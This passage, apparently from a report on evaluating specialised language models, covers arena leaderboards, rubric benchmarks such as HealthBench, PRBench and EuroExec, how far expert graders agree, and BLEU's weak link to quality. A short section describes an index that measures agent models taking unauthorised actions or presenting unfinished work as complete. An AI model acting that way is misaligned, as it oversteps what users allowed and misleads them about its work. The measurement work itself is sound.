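Arena is now a company with a much larger audience. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* in June 2026 that it had passed 700 million conversations and 82 million votes and had more than 10 million visitors a month. The vote total is far larger than the 9.2 million behind the text leaderboard, partly because Arena also ranks models for images, video, web development, search and other tasks. Arena makes money by selling evaluations, including to the developers whose models it ranks.

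Developers of specialised models will probably care most about the rankings by subject and difficulty. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a separate ranking for more demanding prompts, which make up about a third of the total. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added a stricter Expert category, covering 5.5% of prompts, in November 2025. It also added eight occupational leaderboards, including medicine and healthcare, legal and government, and the sciences. Arena selects expert prompts by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need, which doesn't establish that the voter is an expert.

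Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and it has counted the resulting votes since May. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The new votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

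Some of Arena's newer rankings do not rely on preference alone. In conference slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues described human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric". According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company introduced a ranking in July 2026 that also considers the factual accuracy of answers. Later that month it launched AutoEvals, which replaces voters with reward models, which are trained on past votes to predict which answer people will prefer.

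In Agent Mode, which opened in June 2026, models carry out whole tasks such as writing software or researching a question. Users gave it 160,480 tasks in one week. As Arena (2026) explains, the ranking does not use pairwise votes. The site assigns a model to each session at random and measures what happens, so that differences in the average outcome must come from the model or from chance. The first version combined five measures:

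- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the model carried out corrections
- how quickly it recovered from errors in the commands it ran
- whether it tried to use tools that do not exist

Measures like these can also be flawed. Until September 2026, Arena's score for carrying out corrections only covered cases in which a user had corrected the model. A model therefore earned no credit for doing the job properly the first time, and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes. Arena now assesses every turn that it can judge.

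The Alignment Index, which Arena added in October 2026, also uses agent sessions. It measures how often a model takes actions the user did not authorise, attributes something to the wrong source, or presents unfinished work as complete. Users may not notice these faults, so their votes could easily fail to reflect them.

### Arenas for single fields

Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, studied more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 comparisons from Showdown, a rival arena run by the company Scale, and found that users' professions affect both what they ask and which models they prefer. A ranking based on the general public's preferences may therefore be a poor guide for a law firm or a hospital.

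*SciArena* (2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature. Researchers ask about recent work in their fields, read two long answers that draw on published papers, and vote for the one they prefer. They cast more than 20,000 votes in the arena's first eight months. Chatbot Arena collected about twelve times as many in its first nine months, which gives some idea of how many fewer votes a narrower pool of voters produces. SciArena ranks foundation models, which are large models built for general use. It can help a laboratory choose between those, but the developer of a small specialised model would still have to arrange a separate comparison.

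Arena is working with DataTecnica to expand BiomedArena.ai, a similar project for medicine. A much smaller site, described in Chemistry Arena's *Transparent & Open*, compares four models in each voting session and fits Bradley-Terry ratings centred on 1,500. It draws prompts at random from a prepared pool instead of asking voters for their own. This ensures that every question is about chemistry, but a developer who obtained the pool could train a model on it.

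## The case for expert graders and written criteria

BLEU gives a low score to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, and a win rate can reward the clearer of two dangerous answers. A third group of evaluators wants experts in the field to decide, before anyone has seen a model's answer, what a good answer must contain and which errors it must avoid. The experts write these criteria in a list, or rubric, and often give each one a weight. A grader then checks each answer against the rubric.

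A response can satisfy a written criterion in any wording, and a weak opponent cannot raise its score. Developers can also see what the model got wrong. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), who built *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice, criticise arena scores as noisy, subjective and hard to act on. When they grouped their criteria by topic, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on advanced corporate and international tax law and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A win rate between the two models would not have shown that Grok-4 was weak in this area.

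Written criteria also suit fields in which multiple-choice exams have become too easy for models. Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, told Fierce Healthcare that models were scoring close to 100% on questions from doctors' exams, which left little room to measure improvement (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

Evaluators can use expert graders or written criteria without using both. In PRBench and the medical test HealthBench, experts wrote the criteria but a language model applies them. In GDPval, a test of professional work, experts judge the work but choose between whole documents. EuroExec, a test of business advice, is the only one of the four in which experts both wrote the criteria and judged the work.

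### Calculating a rubric score

In HealthBench and PRBench, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and never zero. Criteria with positive points describe something a good answer contains, while criteria with negative points describe a fault. The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the same formula for HealthBench that Akyürek and colleagues use for PRBench:

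Score = points of all the criteria the answer meets ÷ total of the positive points

The table shows how the four answers from the earlier BLEU example score on an invented rubric whose positive points add up to 20. The reference in that example was "give 5 mg of the drug twice a day with food".

| Criterion | Points | "give 50 mg … twice a day with food" | "… 5 mg at breakfast and 5 mg at dinner" | "give 5 mg of the drug" | "give 5mg … twice a day with food" |
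|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose of 5 mg | +8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Says to take it twice a day | +6 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Says to take it with food | +4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Explains what to do after a missed dose | +2 | no | no | no | no |
| Gives a dose above 10 mg | −10 | yes | no | no | no |
| **Rubric score** | | **0%** | **90%** | **40%** | **90%** |
| **BLEU-4** | | **81** | **0** | **43** | **71** |

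The two correct answers now tie at 90%, and the overdose answer falls from first place to last. Without the negative item, it would have scored 50%. Grading still takes some judgement. A strict grader might not accept "at breakfast" as an instruction to take the drug with food, in which case the paraphrase would score 70%.

Under this formula, good points can outweigh a dangerous error. The overdose answer gets the same score as a blank answer, and with a sentence about missed doses it would get 10%. An answer that said only "take 50 mg" would score −50%, but the program averages the scores over all questions and replaces only a negative average with zero. If a model scores 90% on 99 questions and −50% on the last one, its average is 88.6%. This matters in practice because, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores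 within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

Some tests give credit for a case only if the model completes it without a mistake. In one of these, PhysicianBench, models look up patients' records, place orders and write notes in a simulated hospital system. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reports results for 22 models on PhysicianBench and four other medical tests. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of PhysicianBench's 670 checkpoints, but passed every checkpoint in only 62 of the 100 cases. The share of flawless cases matters more to a hospital that needs the whole job done correctly.

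Scores also depend on how the experts phrase a fault. Suppose they replace "gives a dose above 10 mg", worth −10, with "avoids any dose above 10 mg", worth +10. The positive points now total 30, and both the overdose answer and a blank page score 33% instead of 0%. When comparing categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues correct for this by measuring each score from the lowest possible score. A rubric score, like a BLEU score, is meaningful only in relation to its own test.

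### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending where a model has to reply. *TheraAgent* (2026) reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries, representing 26 kinds of medical training, contributed to it over a year. They wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. GPT-4.1 checks the model's reply against one criterion at a time.

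*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), the newer version, is aimed at clinicians. It uses conversations that doctors had with ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three doctors wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The final set has 525 cases from an original pool of 15,079. Cases that are difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the final set as in the pool, and in roughly a third of the cases the doctor was deliberately trying to make the model fail. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a model handles 60% of a doctor's ordinary questions.

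The InclusionMed Collaboration dropped the original HealthBench from its index in 2026 because the benchmark no longer separated eight current models well, but kept HealthBench Professional. Its breakdown of the results shows why a developer might prefer a rubric to a win rate. The ten highest-ranked models all scored better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions.

Long answers have an advantage under a rubric because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional compensates with a penalty, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes:

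Adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

When scores run from 0 to 1, the constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional, so 1,000 extra characters lower the score by 2.9 percentage points. For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original test, the report uses a penalty of 7.8 points.

The length penalty can determine whether a specialised model appears to beat a general one. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters per answer, and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,700. Their scores before the penalty, calculated backwards from the formula, were about 41.7 for KMed-31B and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, based only on the criteria they met. After the penalty, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2. Busy doctors do want shorter answers, but someone had to decide how many points to deduct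 per 1,000 characters, and medical knowledge alone isn't enough to decide that. On HealthBench Professional, KMed-31B was behind with or without the penalty.

### PRBench

PRBench has 600 finance questions and 500 law questions, with 19,356 criteria. The 182 professionals who wrote them had a law degree or, for finance, a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the questions on their own work and on what clients ask them. About 30% of the questions come at the end of a longer conversation.

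Each question has between 10 and 30 criteria. The writers gave each criterion one of six levels of importance before choosing its points. "Critically important" criteria, worth 8 to 10 points, cover what an acceptable answer needs, while "slightly important" ones, worth 1 to 3, cover optional extras. The writers had to make each criterion test only one thing and word it so that most readers would apply it in the same way. Each criterion also had to contain all the information a grader needs, so that someone who doesn't know the tax code can check an answer about it.

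A second expert reviewed each question and rubric, and a program checked that the criteria followed the rules. Other experts then judged the finished criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. A typical question has 16 or 17 criteria, so an independent expert would reject about one per question.

OpenAI's o4-mini does the grading. Akyürek and colleagues chose it after two experts and several models had graded the same answers to 101 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two experts had a kappa of 0.589 with each other, and o4-mini averaged 0.603 with them. So a model can apply a detailed rubric written by experts about as consistently as another expert would, though this doesn't show that the model could have written the rubric.

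### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares outputs in pairs, as arenas do, but uses expert judges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. Each task comes with any files the worker would need and requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides.

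For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, people in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the models and a human professional. The win rate therefore has a baseline that an employer can interpret, unlike a win rate against an older version of the same model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

An expert's preference still mixes several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A buyer who cares mostly about correct calculations might reasonably choose GPT-5 despite its lower win rate. The grading was also not fully blind, because some of Grok's answers mentioned Grok by name.

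Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, to see how bad the losses were. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of all verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% of all verdicts were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that could injure someone. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

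Later users of GDPval have replaced the experts with models. For each task, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a rubric and the two pieces of work. In a check on this method, three judge models agreed exactly with one another in 72% to 77% of comparisons.

### EuroExec

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues published the fullest test of this position, *EuroExec*, in August 2026. They recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on. In one, the chief executive of a German grocery chain must choose between opening 300 stores in northern Italy, forming a joint venture there, and investing mainly at home while testing 40 Italian stores. The expert who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do.

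Before accepting a question, Arnal and colleagues had one small model answer it and another grade the answer against the checklist. If the answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. The results therefore cover questions that were hard for at least one model, and probably understate how well models would do on an executive's everyday questions.

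Six models answered all 413 questions. Two experts graded every answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it, and each used three instruments:

- a rubric with scores from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the field, fit with the local market, reasoning, communication and practicality
- the question's own checklist, with each item marked as met, partly met or missed
- a ranking of all the answers to the question from best to worst

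One expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a question. With two experts and 413 questions, this comes to more than 4,000 hours.

Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist. The table also includes scores from DeepSeek v4-Pro, which judged answers using the same forms, and BLEU scores for 32 questions with an expert-written answer.

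| Model | Questions solved | Rubric, experts | Rubric, judge model | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge model | BLEU, 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% | 3.5 |
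| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% | 2.4 |

For 33 questions, the authors also wrote ideal answers, which other experts graded along with the models' answers. The human answers solved 92.4% of these questions, and Fable 5 solved 39.4%. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the models fall well short of professional standards.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They met 94.9% of the checklist items, against 54.8% for Fable 5. On the rubric, where this knowledge helps less, they scored 4.33 and Fable 5 scored 4.04. Graders ranked the human answer first in 74% of cases, so the humans probably were better, but by less than the solve rates suggest. On HealthBench Professional, by contrast, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than doctors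 from the relevant specialty who had unlimited time and web access.

BLEU was a poor guide to the experts' opinions. Its correlation with their rubric scores was 0.27 across individual answers. All the BLEU scores were between 2.4 and 4.1 out of 100, and such low scores are unsurprising for very long answers with one reference each. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all scored 3.5, although GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many questions as GLM-5.2.

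BLEU's stronger correlation with expert scores at the system level depends largely on one model. Pearson's r between BLEU and the experts' average scores on the same questions is 0.68 across the six models, but only 0.25 without Mistral Large. BLEU scores distinguished Mistral Large as the weakest model but did little to separate the other five.

The judge model ranked all six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the gaps. On the rubric, the experts put Fable 5 ahead of Mistral Large by 1.10 points, and the judge put it ahead by 1.82. On the checklist, the judge widened a gap of 24 percentage points to 34. The judge could therefore identify the best model at a tiny fraction of the cost of the experts, but a buyer who relied on its scores to decide whether that model was worth a higher price could have overpaid.

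DeepSeek v4-Pro also agreed with individual experts more closely than they agreed with one another. When Arnal and colleagues turned the rubric scores into rankings of the six answers, Kendall's tau was 0.48 between the judge and an expert and 0.35 between two experts. They attribute this to the judge's more widely spread scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because wider gaps between scores don't change the order of the answers. The judge may be more consistent than a tired human. Or it may rank the strongest model first on almost every question, which would match the experts fairly often even if the judge couldn't reliably tell when a strong model had written a weak answer.

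### How far experts agree

EuroExec's experts agreed only moderately, which is a problem for the view that expert judgement should be the standard. The table lists their agreement alongside that of the experts in the other tests. The measures of agreement differ, so only the EuroExec figures that use the same measure are directly comparable.

| Test | What two experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
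| EuroExec | The order of six answers | tau 0.34 |
| EuroExec | The order of six answers, based on their checklist marks | tau 0.43 |
| EuroExec | An answer's average rubric score | r 0.29 |
| EuroExec | The share of the checklist that an answer met | r 0.52 |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work was better | 71% |
| PRBench | Whether an answer met a criterion | kappa 0.59 |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer met a criterion | unanimous in 77.5% of cases |

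A tau of 0.34 means that, leaving ties aside, two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation of 0.29 between two experts' rubric scores is barely above BLEU's 0.27. The comparison favours BLEU somewhat, because BLEU was compared with averaged scores, which contain less random error than one expert's scores. Even so, it shows that a single expert's mark out of 5 is weak evidence of an answer's quality.

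The checklists did better than the rubric on both measures, which supports the case for specific criteria. On the grocery question, one expert's rubric scores for an answer averaged 4.2 across the five parts, while the other's averaged 1.8 for the same answer. Yet they agreed almost exactly on the checklist, giving it 2 and 1.5 items out of 8. Both could tell whether the answer gave a yearly breakdown of spending, but they had different ideas of what makes a memo good.

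*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) investigates why doctors disagreed, using 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether an answer met a particular criterion. The doctors marked 77% of the criteria as met. Their agreement was better than chance, but not hugely, as they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, while two doctors marking criteria at random at the same rate would have disagreed in about 35%.

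Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce the variation in verdicts, because differences between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of it. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, and neither the medical specialty nor the conversation's subject explained it. Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of it was chance, because no doctor graded the same case twice. They point to an earlier study of breast biopsies, in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

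Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but in only 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same rate. Doctors therefore seem able to agree on how to grade an answer about an unsettled question as long as they know enough about the patient. Test authors can reduce disagreement by adding the patient's age, medicines and history to the question, but probably not by much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

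*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared how two groups of doctors graded answers to a Chinese medical test. One group had 90 doctors, mostly residents, and the other had 45 who were more senior. Across 82,500 matched decisions about whether answers met criteria, agreement between the groups was "substantial but non-uniform".

Defenders of expert grading can reply that errors in individual marks average out. If graders make independent errors, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

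Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two individual graders, and reliability is the expected correlation between the average scores of two equal-sized groups of graders. For EuroExec's rubric, reliability is 0.45 with two graders and 0.80 with ten. For its checklist, it is 0.68 with two and 0.92 with ten. Using ten graders per answer would have taken more than 20,000 hours.

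Averaging over many questions is cheaper, and it is enough for ranking models. The ten strictest and the ten most lenient EuroExec experts ranked the models in nearly the same order, except that the strict group could not separate the top two. Arnal and colleagues also drew random samples of their questions and found that 100 were typically enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. The evidence therefore supports expert grading much more for comparing models than for judging single answers. The same is true of BLEU, but the experts also separated the models in the middle of the ranking, which BLEU failed to do. A developer who wants to know whether a particular answer is safe should ask several experts, and preferably have them discuss it.

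Arnal and colleagues also argue that disagreement contains useful information because it reflects real differences in professionals' standards. This argument is persuasive for the tone of a memo but less so for a drug dose, where two experts who disagree cannot both be right.

### Cost and repeatability

Each new model added to EuroExec would need almost 700 hours of grading. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each of a model's three attempts at each of 220 tasks. That made 1,980 comparisons per model, and each took over an hour on average. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes and cost about $86 at typical wages, while doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. Checking work is cheaper than producing it, but still too expensive to be a routine step in training a model.

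A test with reference answers takes far less time than expert grading. For *DeepSpecs*, Manvattira, Xu and colleagues (2025) spent about 120 hours, or under 13 minutes per question, collecting 573 questions and answers about 5G mobile networks and having three specialists check them. Testing a new model then takes no further expert time.

The developer of one specialised model can manage with a smaller budget than EuroExec's. Using 100 questions to compare the model before and after training, with two experts grading each answer, would take about 330 hours at EuroExec's pace. Most medical or legal answers would take less time to grade, because EuroExec's were unusually long. But 100 questions were enough to distinguish models that differed clearly, and detecting a small improvement would require more.

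HealthBench and PRBench avoid most of the expense of expert grading because experts write the criteria once and a model applies them to every later answer. This is probably the best trade-off for most developers. These tests are also easier to repeat than EuroExec, whose organisers admit that new graders would produce different numbers and that they will gradually lose access to the original experts.

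However, the score then depends partly on which model is the judge. In PRBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts less well (kappa 0.535) than o4-mini did. In EuroExec, DeepSeek v4-Pro gave Mistral Large 27% on the checklist, while the experts gave it 38%. Rubric scores are hard to compare without the judge's name and version, just as BLEU scores are hard to compare without their settings.

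### Errors the criteria don't cover

A grader who follows a rubric strictly can only penalise faults that its writers foresaw. Suppose a model tells the patient to take 5 mg twice a day with food, and then adds "and an extra dose whenever the symptoms come back". The advice could lead to an overdose, but no single dose is above 10 mg, so the answer keeps its score of 90%. The extra words would lower its BLEU score somewhat, but only because they don't match the reference answer, not because they are dangerous.

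Criteria can also be too narrow to credit a good answer. One question in PRBench asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a financial shock. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to name all four steps on a list. An answer that names three gets none of those points, and neither does one with a better plan that the criterion's writer hadn't thought of. The criterion also seems to break PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing.

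Experts are sometimes wrong. One draft question for EuroExec asked how a Spanish taco chain could introduce the same short menu in all its restaurants, but the question's checklist gave credit for proposing regional menus. An automatic check by a language model caught the contradiction.

Defenders fairly reply that more reviewers find more gaps, which is why at least three doctors worked on each rubric in HealthBench Professional. They also note that test designers can combine fixed criteria with an open judgement, as Arnal and colleagues did when they asked for a ranking as well as a checklist. An expert who notices the advice about extra doses can then rank that answer last even if it scores well on the checklist.

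An expert can catch an error that the written criteria miss, but only by reading the answers, so developers who leave all the grading to a model don't have this check. They can add the missing criterion once someone has discovered the error, but they then have to regrade every earlier model's answers before they can compare the scores.

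## Does word overlap agree with expert judgement?

If BLEU scores rose and fell with experts' grades, developers could skip the thousands of hours of grading that a test like EuroExec needs. Researchers have argued for twenty years about whether they do. In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch and two colleagues pointed to a translation contest in which human judges ranked one system first and BLEU ranked it sixth. In 2018, Ehud Reiter reviewed 284 published correlations between BLEU and human judgements and concluded that they supported BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developers of translation systems, but not for other tasks or for judging single texts.

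Most tests of specialised models fall outside the use that Reiter endorsed. Newer studies in specialised fields report correlations between BLEU and quality from −0.60 to 0.70. The design of each test seems to affect the correlation at least as much as the field does.

### Good answers with low scores

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) studied a system that reads a French description of a plant and answers questions about it. They fine-tuned Llama models on 16,962 expert-checked questions and answers. One biodiversity expert rated 100 of the system's answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy and four other qualities. BLEU's correlation with the accuracy ratings was about 0.22, close to the 0.27 that Arnal and colleagues found for business advice. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, had a slightly higher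 correlation of 0.29.

One question was about the colour of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets. The reference answer was "The hairs are white." The model's answer was that fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs cover the underside. The expert gave this answer full marks for accuracy and completeness, but it had a BLEU score of only 1.7 out of 100 because most of its words are not in the short reference answer.

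In another case, the question asked only about the base of the leaves, but the reference also described their tips. The model correctly answered that the base is wedge-shaped but scored 8.2. An expert can ignore the irrelevant part of the reference, whereas BLEU penalises the answer for leaving it out. In the English version of this example, the answer has 7 words and the reference has 24, so the brevity penalty alone multiplies the score by exp(1 − 24/7), or about 0.09.

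The low correlation is weaker evidence against BLEU than it looks, because nearly all the answers were good. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so the 100 answers lost 26 points in total and at least 74 received full marks. No metric can track differences between answers that the expert rated the same. Nainia and colleagues also warn that answers with high scores can contain serious errors. This is plausible, but the expert gave full marks for accuracy to the answers in all three of their worked examples. The study is better evidence that good answers can score low than that flawed answers can score high.

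*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the spread of quality affects the correlation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten passages came from an explanatory work with two published English translations, and ten came from a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had written it, then settled their disagreements. Each translation's score was 100 minus its error points per 100 words, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

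The specialists gave three translations of the recipes nearly perfect ratings of 95.7, 97.9 and 97.8. The same translations had BLEU scores of 9.1, 13.8 and 17.6.

BLEU also exaggerated the difference in quality between the two works. Without the three hardest recipe passages, the specialists' average ratings for the two works were only 2.1 points apart, but the average BLEU score was still 47% lower for the recipes. One likely reason is that the recipes had one reference translation each, while the explanatory passages had two. The models may also have partly memorised the published translations.

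The table shows how well three metrics agreed with the specialists on each work.

| | Explanatory work | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Standard deviation of the ratings | 4.8 | 26.2 |
| BLEU's correlation with the ratings | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| BERTScore's correlation | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET's correlation | −0.07 | 0.62 |

On the explanatory work, where almost every translation was good, all three metrics look useless. A narrow spread of quality would produce much of this effect even if the metrics worked equally well on both texts. Suppose a metric responds to quality in the same way in two sets of answers and makes random errors of the same size. If its correlation is r in the set with the wide spread, its expected correlation in the narrow set is:

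Expected correlation = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

k is the standard deviation of the ratings in the narrow set divided by that in the wide set, which is 0.18 for the Galen translations. BLEU's correlation should fall from 0.42 to 0.08, and the observed −0.08 is consistent with that, given only 30 translations. BERTScore's should fall from 0.85 to 0.28, so the observed −0.10 is somewhat worse than expected from the narrower spread alone.

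This calculation partly excuses BLEU, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two decent models. Even the 0.42 correlation depends heavily on two recipe passages that all three models translated very badly. When Zainaldin and colleagues correlated the ranks of the scores instead of their values, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, BLEU's correlation on the recipes was no longer statistically significant.

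### German law exams

The best evidence for BLEU comes from *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal reasoning in German. The study collected three solutions to each of 15 exam cases: one written by a person without AI, one by a person with AI, and one by a language model. Three graders marked each solution without knowing its origin. BLEU's correlation with the average grade was 0.70. A judge model that applied a detailed rubric reached 0.76, which is little better given a sample of only 45 solutions.

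German law students learn to write in a fixed pattern. They name the rule that might apply, define its conditions, test the facts against each condition, and state the result. A good solution therefore shares many phrases with the reference, including the relevant section numbers and standard definitions. A solution that overlooks a legal issue will usually lack the related phrases.

If the 45 solutions were independent, the confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.51 to 0.82, but they cover only 15 cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The correlation also weakened, though it did not disappear, when Nagl and colleagues controlled for length. Longer solutions can cover more issues and are less likely to incur the brevity penalty, so a simple word count would reproduce some of BLEU's agreement with experts.

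The graders also used a rubric tied to the same reference solution. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some correlation with BLEU likely for any competent grader. A student who reached a defensible result by an unusual route could get a lower BLEU score and lower marks from the graders. That may be acceptable in an exam, where the reference sets the standard, but marks from lawyers without the reference might correlate less with BLEU.

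BLEU agreed less well on the larger parts of the test, where the judge model's scores replaced human grades. Its correlation with those scores was 0.42 on almost 7,000 solutions to published exam cases and 0.13 on 6,365 answers to short questions about legal principles. Each short question requires a yes or no with an explanation, so an answer can share much of the reference's wording and still give the wrong yes or no.

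### Pathology and astronomy

In a pathology study too, the model with the highest overlap scores was the one experts rated highest. Alfasly, Uegami and colleagues (2026), in *WILSON*, built a model that writes descriptions of tissue slides and compared it with two others. They calculated overlap scores on 1,000 descriptions of slides from the Mayo Clinic, and five pathologists rated the models' descriptions of 50 slides on a scale from 0 to 10.

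| | WILSON | PRISM2 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (out of 100) | 25.6 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| BERTScore (out of 100) | 87.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| Pathologists' average rating | 5.76 | 5.41 | 3.62 |

ROUGE-L ranked the three models in the same order as the pathologists did, while BERTScore ranked PRISM2 first. But WILSON's ROUGE-L score was 53% higher than PRISM2's, even though the pathologists' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Alfasly and colleagues had adapted WILSON's text generator to Mayo Clinic reports but had not adapted the other two models, so some of WILSON's lead in overlap probably reflects the clinic's style. On 48 slides from another collection, WILSON again had the highest overlap scores, and the pathologists clearly preferred it to both other models.

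In astronomy, models with higher BLEU scores tended to give less correct answers. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 204 written problems from American astronomy olympiads. GPT-5 compared each answer with the reference solution and scored it 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The correlation between the models' average BLEU and correctness scores was −0.60.

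AstroLLaMA, a small model specialised in astronomy, scored higher on BLEU than the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.08 against 1.15 out of 100), but its average mark for correctness was much lower (0.08 against 0.68). The two measures also disagreed on AstroSage 70B, another specialised model. It averaged 0.33 for correctness, against 0.26 for Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same size, but its BLEU score was slightly lower.

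Lama and colleagues used no human graders. This matters less for olympiad problems than it would for open-ended advice, because most olympiad problems have a definite solution. When Claude regraded the answers of five models, the strongest models still scored highest, but one weaker model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.49.

On the same answers, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.68 with correctness. The signs may be opposite because stronger models show more working. Each extra step lowers BLEU's precision, but it can also add words from the reference solution, which raises ROUGE-L's recall. Lama and colleagues did not test this explanation.

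### When overlap is informative

The table brings together BLEU's results from the tests above.

| Test | Who judged the quality | What the correlation covers | BLEU's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botany | One expert | 100 answers | 0.22 |
| Galen, explanatory work | Specialists, by consensus | 30 translations | −0.08 |
| Galen, drug recipes | Specialists, by consensus | 30 translations | 0.42 |
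| German law, exam cases | Three graders per solution | 45 solutions | 0.70 |
| German law, short questions | A judge model | 6,365 answers | 0.13 |
| Astronomy | A judge model | Averages of 14 models | −0.60 |

BLEU agreed best with the graders on the exam cases, where the solutions varied widely in quality, good solutions had to use much the same terms, and the graders worked from the same reference. The botany answers also used fixed terms, but they varied too little in quality. The astronomy models varied enormously and the judge had the reference, but the right vocabulary did not help a model that made a calculation error.

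Even the exam result provides little evidence about a model fine-tuned on answers from the same source as the references, because the training alone can raise the overlap. The developer of such a model would need experts to grade a sample of answers from before and after the training, and could then check whether BLEU rose on the answers the experts thought had improved.

### Large percentages from tiny scores

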